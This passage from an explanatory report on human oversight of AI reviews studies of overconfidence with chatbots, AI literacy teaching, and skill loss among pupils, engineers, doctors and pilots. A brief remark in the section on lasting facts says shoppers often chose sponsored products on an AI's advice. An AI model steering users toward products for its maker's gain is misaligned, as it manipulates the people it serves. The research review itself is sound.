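The experiments on AI only partly support that prediction. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people consult ChatGPT on each of 20 logic problems from the US Law School Admission Test. In the first experiment, 246 people solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. By one statistical estimate, they were about twice as biased in their own favour as 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

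For the second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group and offered everyone a small bonus for estimating their score accurately:

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |

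Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. AI raised scores and estimates by about the same amount. The title of an announcement from HIIT, a Finnish research institute, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, therefore claims more than this experiment supports.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong, with or without AI. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was surer of the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, compared with 50% by chance. An overseer who rechecked only the answers she doubted would do little better than one who rechecked at random.

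Much of the error in the AI group concerned the chatbot. After the first experiment, people guessed that ChatGPT alone would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems, when it actually averaged 13.7. They overrated themselves by less, guessing that they would have solved about 12 unaided, whereas people in the earlier study had averaged 9.5. They also did little to find out how good the chatbot was, since about three-quarters of their nearly 12,000 messages mainly copied the problem into the chat. Knowing that it solved about 14 of 20 such problems would have given them good reason to lower their estimates.

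Other experiments point in different directions. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test, out of six points. On average they underestimated themselves, by 0.93 points if they had worked without AI and by 0.53 if they had used it without any extra support. The differences between groups could be due to chance. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Access to it cut people's accuracy from 27% to 9%, and the share willing to admit that they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying them raised accuracy only to 16% and the share admitting ignorance only to 8%. The experiment can't show how often people go wrong with a good model, but it does show that they can lose the sense of not knowing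 that would prompt an overseer to stop and check.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests why. People normally start to monitor their own thinking when something feels difficult, and an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling. This may matter more for learning than for a single task, because students who overestimate their skills have no reason to practise more. A review of AI in classrooms by Microsoft, which sells AI tools, describes experiments by Lehmann and colleagues in which students who learned the programming language Python with an AI system rated their skills more highly than their graded work justified.

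### What knowledge workers say about their own thinking

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 real examples of AI use from 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. People reported thinking critically about the task in 555 of the examples (59%). They were less likely to report this when they were more confident that AI could do the task, and more likely to when they were more confident in their own ability to do it.

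The survey can't show that AI weakens critical thinking, though reports often treat this result as evidence that it does. All the data are self-reported, including the measure of critical thinking, which was a yes-or-no question. People who are confident in their skills may simply like to describe themselves as critical thinkers. Lee and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone's confidence was justified. It is sensible for an accountant to stop checking each spreadsheet AI formats if she has found that it formats them correctly, but careless if she has only assumed so.

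The examples illustrate what checking involves. A teacher who asked for a picture about hand washing noticed that it had no soap dispensers and asked again. Others ran the code they had received or compared an answer with outside sources. They mostly used knowledge of their own work, not of AI.

### What AI literacy asks people to know

Governments have nonetheless begun to write down what everyone should know about AI. The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for schools in May 2025. It lists 22 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. Some are technical. The one closest to supervising AI is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject its output. The OECD also plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 through PISA, which compares 15-year-olds across countries. The test would use simulated websites,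 social media and AI tools.

European law is vaguer. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition also covers people affected by AI, as Nevada's claimant would be if she lived in Europe, but Article 4 covered only staff and others working on an organisation's behalf. The duty was disputed when the EU amended the Act in 2026. The Commission had proposed that it and national governments should only encourage organisations to train their staff. Neither the original duty nor the Commission's proposal required evidence that trained staff catch more errors.

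Such evidence would have to come from watching people work, because questionnaires are a bad substitute. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2 in both experiments), and people who overrate their scores may also overrate their technical knowledge. Robin Welsch, who worked on the research, told HIIT that AI literacy might be too technical to help people use AI well. PISA's plan to give pupils realistic tasks is better than asking them what they know.

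### Less trust or better judgement?

A course on AI can easily make people trust it less, but teaching appropriate reliance is harder. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines this as telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. The mammography experiment showed why a test of appropriate reliance has to include both right and wrong advice.

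Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran such a test with 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. A randomly chosen half read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent about four minutes on it, while the others read only a brief introduction. Everyone then received ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one. The last row of the table follows from the other two, because half of the advice was right:

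| | Read about ChatGPT's limits | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 63% | 81% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 51% | 44% |
| Made the right choice overall | 57% | 62.5% |

The small improvement in rejecting wrong advice could easily be due to chance, while the drop in accepting right advice probably wasn't. The lesson seems to have made the pupils more suspicious but no better at telling right advice from wrong. It would do more harm with a more accurate chatbot. If only one answer in ten were wrong and the pupils behaved the same way, those who had read about the chatbot's limits would make the right choice 62% of the time and the others 77%.

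Telling pupils to slow down might not help either. Those who thought for longer accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often.

One puzzle gave four children's ages as 3, 8, 12 and 14, but ChatGPT's solution included a six-year-old, and 21 of the 36 pupils accepted it. In another, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 pupils accepted the answer. To notice a mistake like this, pupils have to read the working and remember that an object can't weigh less than zero, and a lesson on how language models predict text doesn't help with that.

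This trial had 36 pupils and a four-minute lesson, so it can't rule out benefits from better teaching. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In one, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. But two German experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau fit the Estonian result. Participants classified images with advice from an AI system that gradually got worse. According to TRR 318, the research centre where Peters and Scharlau work, urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

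Practice may work better than warnings. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop. The pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes and practised on real tasks by predicting whether a question would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the question. Two days later, they and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

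Pupils from the workshop accepted incomplete questions less often than the control group (52% compared with 67%), but accepted good ones almost as often (74% compared with 79%). When they used an incomplete question, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct. This looks more like discernment than general distrust. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

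The result is promising but tentative. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random. They also left out 27 pupils who had attended the workshop but missed the test, and if those pupils were weaker or less interested, the workshop would look more effective than it was. Nobody knows whether the habits lasted beyond two days. The pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking had almost no relation to their scores, which is another reason not to judge such teaching by a survey.

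Under-reliance on AI may be a bigger problem in a class than over-reliance. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students taking quizzes with ChatGPT, about 15% of attempts failed because the student ignored a correct suggestion, and fewer failed because the student followed an incorrect one. A teacher who assumed that everyone trusted AI too much would have made those students' results worse.

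### Facts that date and facts that last

Many people object that whatever schools teach about AI will be out of date within a year or so, and they are right about much of what schools might teach. Chatbots were once notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and ChatGPT's solutions to the Estonian puzzles date from 2024. A pupil who concluded then that AI can't do mathematics would have been badly wrong by September 2026, when OpenAI published its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Lessons on which buttons to press, which model is best or how to phrase a request would also go out of date.

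Other knowledge should last longer. AI systems learn from data, so they are likely to do worse where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a recent change in Nevada's benefit rules, and they can reproduce mistakes that were common in that data. Their writing can be fluent even when it is wrong. Companies also build them for their own purposes. Knowing that would have been useful to the shoppers who so often chose a sponsored product on an AI's advice, and it would be useful to a claimant too. If she knows that the agency and its supplier agreed on an acceptable error rate, she can ask what it is and who measured it.

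None of this shows whether a particular answer is wrong. Even the lasting facts can mislead people who reason from them too confidently. "It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how language models start their training, but it has led many people to underestimate what the models can do.

The most useful fact to know in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment would have been that ChatGPT solved about 14 in 20 of the problems, but facts like that go out of date. Published scores don't help ordinary users much because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, few people know what 85% on a standard AI test means for them. But pupils can learn to measure a system's accuracy themselves by giving it 20 questions of the kind they care about and counting the right answers. This method doesn't go out of date, because they can repeat it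 when the model changes.

They would also need to know some statistics to interpret the count. If a system gets 18 of 20 right, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. To check whether Nevada's tool met its 90% standard, a referee would need several hundred appeals and someone to decide each one without the tool.

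## How AI use affects the building and keeping of skills

To find out how accurate an AI tool is, someone has to decide cases without it. People who use the tool every day may lose that ability, and people who start out with the tool may never gain it. Studies of these effects among school pupils, programmers, doctors and pilots have found large harms in some settings and clear benefits in others. The results seem to depend more on how people use a tool than on whether they use one.

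### Why easy practice can teach less

Trying to recall something strengthens memory more than rereading it does, although it rarely feels that way at the time. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read two short passages, then reread one and write down what they could remember of the other. Students tested five minutes later recalled more of the passage they had reread (81% compared with 75%), but those tested a week later recalled more of the passage they had practised recalling (56% compared with 42%). Testing only after five minutes would have made rereading look like the better way to study.

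Psychologists call this retrieval practice. It is a "desirable difficulty", meaning that it slows learners down or causes more mistakes during practice but helps them remember more later. Mixing different types of problem is another. A pupil who does 20 area problems in a row knows which formula to use before she reads the question. If the teacher mixes in problems about perimeter and volume, she gets more of them wrong, but she also practises choosing a method, as she will have to in an exam. A chatbot can remove both difficulties by choosing the method and supplying the formula before she has tried to remember it.

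Difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. When the feedback told students what to change, their odds of revising their work were about three times as high as when it only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often couldn't act on the prompts. Revising isn't the same as learning, but a student who gives up learns little, so a school can't improve learning simply by refusing to help.

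### Skills never formed and skills lost

Nevada could run short of competent referees in two ways. Current referees may get worse at deciding appeals if they only sign AI drafts, which would be deskilling, and new referees who learn from those drafts may never become good at it. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so a few unaided cases a month might be enough for experienced referees, but new ones would need the training their colleagues had.

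The two problems are easy to confuse. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, had computer science students write three short programs, some with ChatGPT and the rest with ordinary web search. The 55 students in the analysis then answered questions about the work from memory, once straight away and again two days later:

| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
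|---|---|---|
| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

Neither group forgot much in two days, so the gap in the last row is mostly due to the ChatGPT group having learned less to begin with. Some questions were also about details of the submitted code, which students who hadn't written it were unlikely to remember, so the gap in general programming knowledge may be smaller.

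Skills can also fail to form at work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites research on surgical robots. The robots put an expert surgeon in control at a console and left trainees with less to do. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find their own ways to learn.

### Taking the AI away

Most experiments on how people build skills let them practise with AI and then test them without it. In the best-known one, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 Turkish high-school students practise mathematics and take a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session. Some practised without AI, some used a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. Students with the plain chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in the exam. Students with the hints did 127%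 better in practice and did not do detectably worse in the exam.

The hints therefore seem to have prevented the harm, but they didn't raise exam scores, even though practice scores had more than doubled. The experiment also can't show that withholding the solutions made the difference, because the researchers had given the hint version the right answers and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which made it more reliable too. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, Bastani worries that people who lean on these tools won't build the basic skills they need to use them well.

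In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues found that students in an introductory physics course at Harvard learned more, in less time, from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a class that taught the same material through group work and discussion. The tutor took students through problems one step at a time. But the researchers tested students right after each lesson, so the gain may not have lasted, and Harvard students are more likely than most to use a tutor as its designers intend.

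Adults who already have a related skill can also learn less when they use AI. In a 2026 Anthropic study by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software engineers learned Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap of 17 percentage points (0.74 standard deviations) is a relative drop of about 25%, compared with 17% in the Turkish exam. The engineers with AI did not finish significantly sooner.

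The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and fixing mistakes in code). The gap was widest for debugging. During the task, the typical engineer without AI ran into three errors and had to solve them, while the typical engineer with AI ran into only one. The debugging result is some of the most relevant evidence for supervising AI, because a person who checks AI-written code has to find its mistakes. Among the engineers with AI, those who asked it to explain concepts did well on the quiz, while those who had it write or debug the code did badly. But they chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious engineers who would have learned more anyway.

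Larger trials show a similar pattern. Fan describes experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 people in total. AI improved people's work while they had it but lowered their later unaided scores by about 0.42 SD, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. According to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), the tasks were mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, and people who had used AI also became less persistent. Fan also describes a smaller experiment by Barcaui, in which 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

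Some meta-analyses report much better results. One that Fan cites found that using ChatGPT improved performance by an average of 0.7 SD. But reviews that separate performance from learning find a short-term boost and uncertain benefits afterwards. In another review, only 21% of the 56 studies had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. The trials that took AI away are more informative about learning, but none of them shows what happens when pupils use it unsupervised for years.

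### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The largest study of that kind, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. It combined 30 months of exam results with homework records from an online platform, which recorded when pupils opened and submitted each assignment. In June 2025 the local education authority asked the pupils whether they used generative AI and when they had started. About 80% said they used it, up from almost none in 2022. The pupils chose their own tools and could use them however they liked.

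Six months or more after pupils started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher than they would have been without it, and they finished an assignment in about 45 minutes instead of 64. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Pupils who took county-wide exams, which were the same at every school, showed a similar drop of about 23%, so teachers changing their own exams can't explain the result.

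Strömberg and colleagues couldn't assign AI to pupils at random, so they used difference-in-differences. If Mei starts using AI in January and Jun never uses it, this method compares the change in Mei's exam scores with the change in Jun's. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the average for pupils not using AI.

| | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei, who starts using AI in January | 102 | 80 | −22 |
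| Jun, who never uses AI | 100 | 98 | −2 |

Comparing their June scores would ignore the fact that Mei started out ahead. Looking only at Mei's own drop would ignore whatever lowered Jun's score too, such as a harder exam. The method subtracts one change from the other:

estimated effect = (80 − 102) − (98 − 100) = −20

This comparison works only if Mei's score would have changed as much as Jun's had she not started using AI. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the scores of users and non-users moved together beforehand. They did in this county, where the average scores of pupils in the ten months before they started using AI were within about 0.2% of those of pupils who never used it.

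The losses were concentrated among pupils who probably had AI do their homework. Strömberg and colleagues counted pupils as outsourcing if they took less than 50 minutes per assignment, less time than even the fastest non-users needed. By that definition, 81% of pupils who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing. These pupils got high homework marks and very low exam scores. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time.

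These more careful users had average exam scores before they started using AI, so they weren't just the best pupils, but they may have had more self-discipline or stricter parents. Making the other pupils spend an hour on their homework might not help if they spent the extra 15 minutes watching videos.

Pupils who said they used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5% in exams, while those who used it for five hours or more lost about 30%. The losses were largest in social science (27%), which few experiments cover, and smallest in Chinese (9%). Pupils in the top third before AI lost 24%, and those in the bottom third lost 16%. The strongest pupils may have had the most to lose by no longer doing their own homework. Some of them would presumably have become the specialists society relies on to oversee AI.

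A teacher could miss a 20% drop because they usually see a pupil's marks in only one subject. Among pupils not using AI, drops of that size occurred in about 4% of the monthly records for a single subject, but hardly ever in the average across all subjects. Pupils see all their marks, but they could also miss the decline because it took months and their homework was getting better. Strömberg and colleagues also cite research in which students took the effort of active learning as a sign that they were learning less.

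### How far to trust the Chinese estimate

The analysis depends on when each pupil started using AI, and the dates come from one survey in which pupils looked back as far as three years. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for the tools, but nobody knows how many did. A pupil whose marks fell last spring might well remember starting to use AI around then, which would make the link between AI use and falling marks look stronger than it was. Strömberg and colleagues point out that exam scores did not begin to drop before the reported start dates, as they would have if pupils had reported starting later than they did.

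The earliest start dates are hard to believe. Some pupils said they had started in September or October 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and pupils in mainland China had to get around a block to use it. Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, appeared in August 2023. Yet the estimates show these pupils losing about 25% in exams by early 2023. If a pupil really started in 2024, their scores should not have fallen a year earlier, so wrong dates alone don't explain the loss. Something other than outsourced homework may have lowered these pupils' marks.

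This affects two of the headline results. Strömberg and colleagues report that the loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers adapted. To rule out a change in the kind of pupil using AI, they followed a fixed group, but these were pupils who said they had started in October 2022, before Doubao existed. They also report that pupils who had used AI for at least two years lost 24% in the high-school entrance exam and 18% in the college entrance exam. Those pupils must have started by June 2023, also before Doubao existed, and there were few of them. Across all users, the average loss in each entrance exam was about 7%.

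Using pupils who never adopted AI as the comparison is also risky, because by June 2025 they were only one pupil in five and may have differed from the rest in other ways. They closely resembled the others in earlier exam scores and family background, but some of the background data look unreliable. About three-quarters of families were recorded as having incomes below 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, in a county whose economic output was almost $6,000 a year per person. Some pupils may also have hidden their AI use from a survey that their own teachers sent out. If those pupils used it heavily, the true loss would be larger than the estimate.

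Strömberg and colleagues repeated the analysis with a comparison group that also included pupils who had not yet started using AI. The results and standard errors for homework scores, homework time and exam scores all match the originals to two decimal places. Such a close match would be very unlikely if the comparison group had really changed, so this check may not have worked as intended.

Something else could also have both lowered pupils' marks and led them to use AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils in their data lost more than 20% over six months without using AI. If family crises were behind the result, they should have caused many such drops in 2022 and 2023, when most pupils were not yet using AI. Most of the county's pupils also took up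 AI, and they can't all have had a crisis in the same month. Such events may have increased the estimate, but they probably don't account for most of it.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. A drop of 1.4 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the year group to below about 92% of it. The World Bank calls this extraordinarily large by the standards of education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 SD from AI tutoring in Nigeria. The figure is so large partly because an average over seven to nine subjects varies less from pupil to pupil than a mark in one subject, so the same drop is a larger number of standard deviations. In mathematics alone, the loss was 22%, or 0.84 SD. But the 1.4 SD figure also uses a spread of scores that AI had already widened. Measured against the spread in September 2022, the drop in average scores would be between about 1.75 and 2 SD.

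The damage is also surprisingly large given that AI saved pupils only 2.2 to 2.8 of the 42 to 44 hours they spent studying each week. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable because it makes pupils retrieve what they have learned, and that pupils who skip it then understand less of the next lesson. Pupils who outsource their weekend homework may also outsource smaller tasks during the week. These explanations are plausible, but the homework records can't confirm them.

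Other data support the direction of the result. Fan describes research by Rismanchian and colleagues on 3.2 million interactions with an American learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. It is reasonable to believe that outsourcing homework harmed the learning of many of the Chinese pupils, but not to expect a 20% drop in exam scores elsewhere.

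### Fifteen-year-olds in 91 countries

The 2025 PISA tests cover far more countries but offer weaker evidence about causes. More than 760,000 students aged 15 took the tests and reported how often they used AI chatbots for schoolwork. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who never or almost never used AI to draft written assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. The 28-point gap, which takes account of family background, is about 0.3 standard deviations.

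The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that students who used AI for specific tasks such as summarising or drafting scored around 20 points lower on average than those who didn't. But students who used it about once a week to help them learn did about as well as non-users. The Star reports that these weekly users scored slightly higher than everyone else.

These are correlations from a single point in time. Daily users may score lower because AI does their work, or they may use AI daily because they find the work hard. PISA can't check how each student was doing before, as Strömberg and colleagues did. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports the OECD's own warning that AI isn't necessarily what lowers the scores, because the students who take it up may differ from the rest and use it in different ways. The good results of weekly users don't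 prove that moderate use helps either, because these students may be moderate and organised in other ways.

Chatbots also cannot explain the whole decline in PISA scores. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. AI may have contributed to the particularly steep drop in the last three years, but so may anything else that changed in those years.

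Among students who use AI daily, those whose lessons regularly included assessing AI-generated information scored 13 points higher in science than the rest. This could mean that practice in checking AI output protects learning. But the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report, notes that advantaged students get such lessons more often. Schools that offer these lessons may also be better in other ways.

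### Doctors and pilots who already had the skill

Researchers know less about how experts lose skills than about how students fail to gain them. The most widely cited evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen but still did some examinations without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

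If AI caused the drop, it did so within months and in doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study did not include centres that carried on without AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. The four centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been hurrying. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Unless the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, this suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that working conditions had got worse.

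It is also possible that the doctors kept their skill but stopped looking as carefully. Someone used to seeing a box appear around each growth may wait for it even when the system is off. The patient is no better off, but the remedy is different, because a reminder or a change of routine might restore a doctor's attention, while a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations after telling them there was something to find.

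Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than most people have worked with AI. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising when an instrument had failed.

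These are close to the skills a supervisor of AI needs. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at them, so those who followed what it was doing may have kept in practice. But Casner and colleagues tested few pilots, and only once, so they couldn't tell whether those who struggled had lost these skills or had never been good at them. The pilots who paid attention may also have been better pilots all along.

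Pilots' hand-flying skills may fade without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Recent practice was a better predictor of their precision than total flying experience. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. People who check AI work may likewise need regular practice doing that work without AI, however experienced they are.

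Experts can also gain from AI. Yao describes an experiment in which patent lawyers worked with AI for three months and then did a task without it. The senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had it. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers think some juniors used AI to learn faster while others let it replace their learning. An employer who looked only at the average would miss the juniors who were falling behind.

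When a call centre's AI assistant stopped working, staff who had been using it still handled customers' questions faster than before they started using it. They may have learned good answers by seeing them many times a day.

### Who does the thinking

People who have AI produce the answer tend to learn less, while those who use it for explanations, hints or a better opponent often learn at least as much as others. This pattern fits the Turkish students, the engineers learning Trio, the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Chinese pupils, and the Middlebury students, whose unaided essays improved only if they had collaborated with AI. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, according to research that Yao cites. The computer was their opponent, so they still had to choose their own moves.

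How often people ask for help may matter less than how much they think for themselves first. Wu and colleagues had 124 adults solve puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the experiment, some could give up a fraction of a point to have an AI reveal the position of one object. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more by the end. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for this share of time and people's initial ability.

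Wu and colleagues varied the price of help at random. People who had cheap help seemed to improve less than those who had none, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People also decided for themselves how long to think before asking. Fan points out that researchers in the other experiments have likewise randomly assigned access to AI and the kind of help it gives, but never how much of the thinking people do. More capable or motivated people may do more of their own thinking and also learn more for other reasons.

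Yao's own research suggests that the effect of AI use may depend on the kind of person using it. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, and looked for possible signs of AI use in their practice records, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections. Ordinary users with more of these signs improved slightly more slowly. But among recent entrants who had qualified for an elite contest that bans AI, teams whose members had shifted further towards this style of practice did better. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds had filtered out people who used AI in place of practice. The records can't confirm this because they don't show who used AI, and the signs could also come from growing skill.

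A more direct trial would give everyone the same AI system and randomly require half of them to write down their own attempt before seeing its answer. If both groups did equally well without AI some months later, that would be strong evidence against the idea that people must do the thinking themselves. If those who made their own attempt did better, schools could adopt the same requirement at little cost, without banning AI or buying a special tutor.

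None of this research measured whether people became better or worse at overseeing AI. The tests covered solving problems, remembering facts, writing, flying and finding growths. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz came closest to testing whether people can catch an AI system's mistakes. Someone who has read AI drafts for a year might be worse at writing them but better at noticing where they usually go wrong. To find out, researchers would have to give people with different histories of AI use a set of AI outputs, some with errors, and count both the errors they caught and the sound work they wrongly rejected.

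## Curricular choices and who needs which capacity

No school can teach every pupil to read brain scans, test a benefits tool for bias and judge whether a formal proof proves the right theorem. A society can manage when most people lack all of these skills, as long as some people have them and the rest know when to consult those people. A government therefore has to work out who needs which capacity before it decides what schools should teach.

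### Why nobody can check everything

Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read the research. Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that everyone holds countless beliefs of this kind and can't avoid doing so. Nobody has time to look into them all, and some of the evidence makes sense only to people with years of training.

Hardwig thinks these beliefs can still be reasonable. A patient who has good reason to think that her cardiologist has good reasons for a diagnosis can reasonably believe it, even if she couldn't follow the explanation. If she insisted on working everything out for herself, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known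 how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

A chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and automation can remove that person without anyone noticing. Suppose a claimant trusts the agency, the agency trusts the referee's signature, the referee trusts the tool's draft, and no person in the chain has read the file. Trusting the tool could still be reasonable if a few people who can decide appeals themselves had tested it and found that it rarely made mistakes.

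Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Otherwise, they may raise objections but should let the experts judge whether they are sound. This deference applies only within the expert's field. The Nevada claimant knows better than the referee whether she resigned, so she has no reason to defer on that question, however well the referee knows the law.

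### Twenty people with the same blind spot

Depending on others works best when they notice different things. Suppose 20 people see an AI system's output, and each has a 10% chance of noticing a particular fault. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices is 88%:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Now suppose that half the time they all share a blind spot that hides the fault, perhaps because they had the same training or check their work with the same chatbot. The chance falls to 44%:

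0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44

Adding 20 more people with the same blind spot would raise the chance that someone notices the fault only to 49%. Training the original 20 as two groups of ten with independent blind spots would raise it to about 55%, if each blind spot hid the fault half the time. This is a reason not to rely solely on the same checklist for AI output to train every pupil.

More people watching also means more false alarms. If each of the 20 people wrongly suspects 5% of sound outputs, independently of the others, then 64% of the sound outputs they all see will get at least one objection. Someone has to sort through these objections, and that takes more expertise than raising them.

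### What everyone needs and what specialists can do for them

Anyone may one day have to contest a decision, which requires reading it closely, finding the reason it depends on, and checking whether the facts support that reason. People also need a sense of how large figures normally are, the habit of asking "compared with what?", and enough knowledge of institutions to know that they can appeal and who might help, but they don't need to know how a language model works.

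Professionals mostly supervise AI, so they need to be able to do a good part of the work themselves. In *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, Alenezi (2026) argues this for software engineers who direct AI agents, and proposes that they learn to understand programs before supervising the systems that write them. The proposal combines research from several fields, but Alenezi has not tested it on students.

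They also have to decide what to check most carefully. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 people who design or study software systems. The group agreed that how much to check a decision should depend on how uncertain it is and how hard it would be to change later. One participant would accept work without fully understanding it if any damage was likely to be limited. This is sensible, but people need to know a system well to predict how far a fault in it could spread.

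A few specialists need to understand AI systems well enough to test them over thousands of cases. They can find patterns that no claimant could see in her own ruling, but they can't do all the oversight themselves. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova et al., 2026) reports that researchers at a workshop agreed that overseeing AI in education takes a combination of technical, subject, teaching and practical expertise. They also debated whether to prepare people for AI systems whose workings they can't see or to demand systems whose outputs can be explained, and most favoured doing both.

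In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) propose developing the capacity for oversight much more widely, through schools, professional training and adult education. They expect this to cost less over time than relying on audits and regulation, but give no figures. Wider education would help people notice more faults, but it wouldn't give them an auditor's access to other people's rulings.

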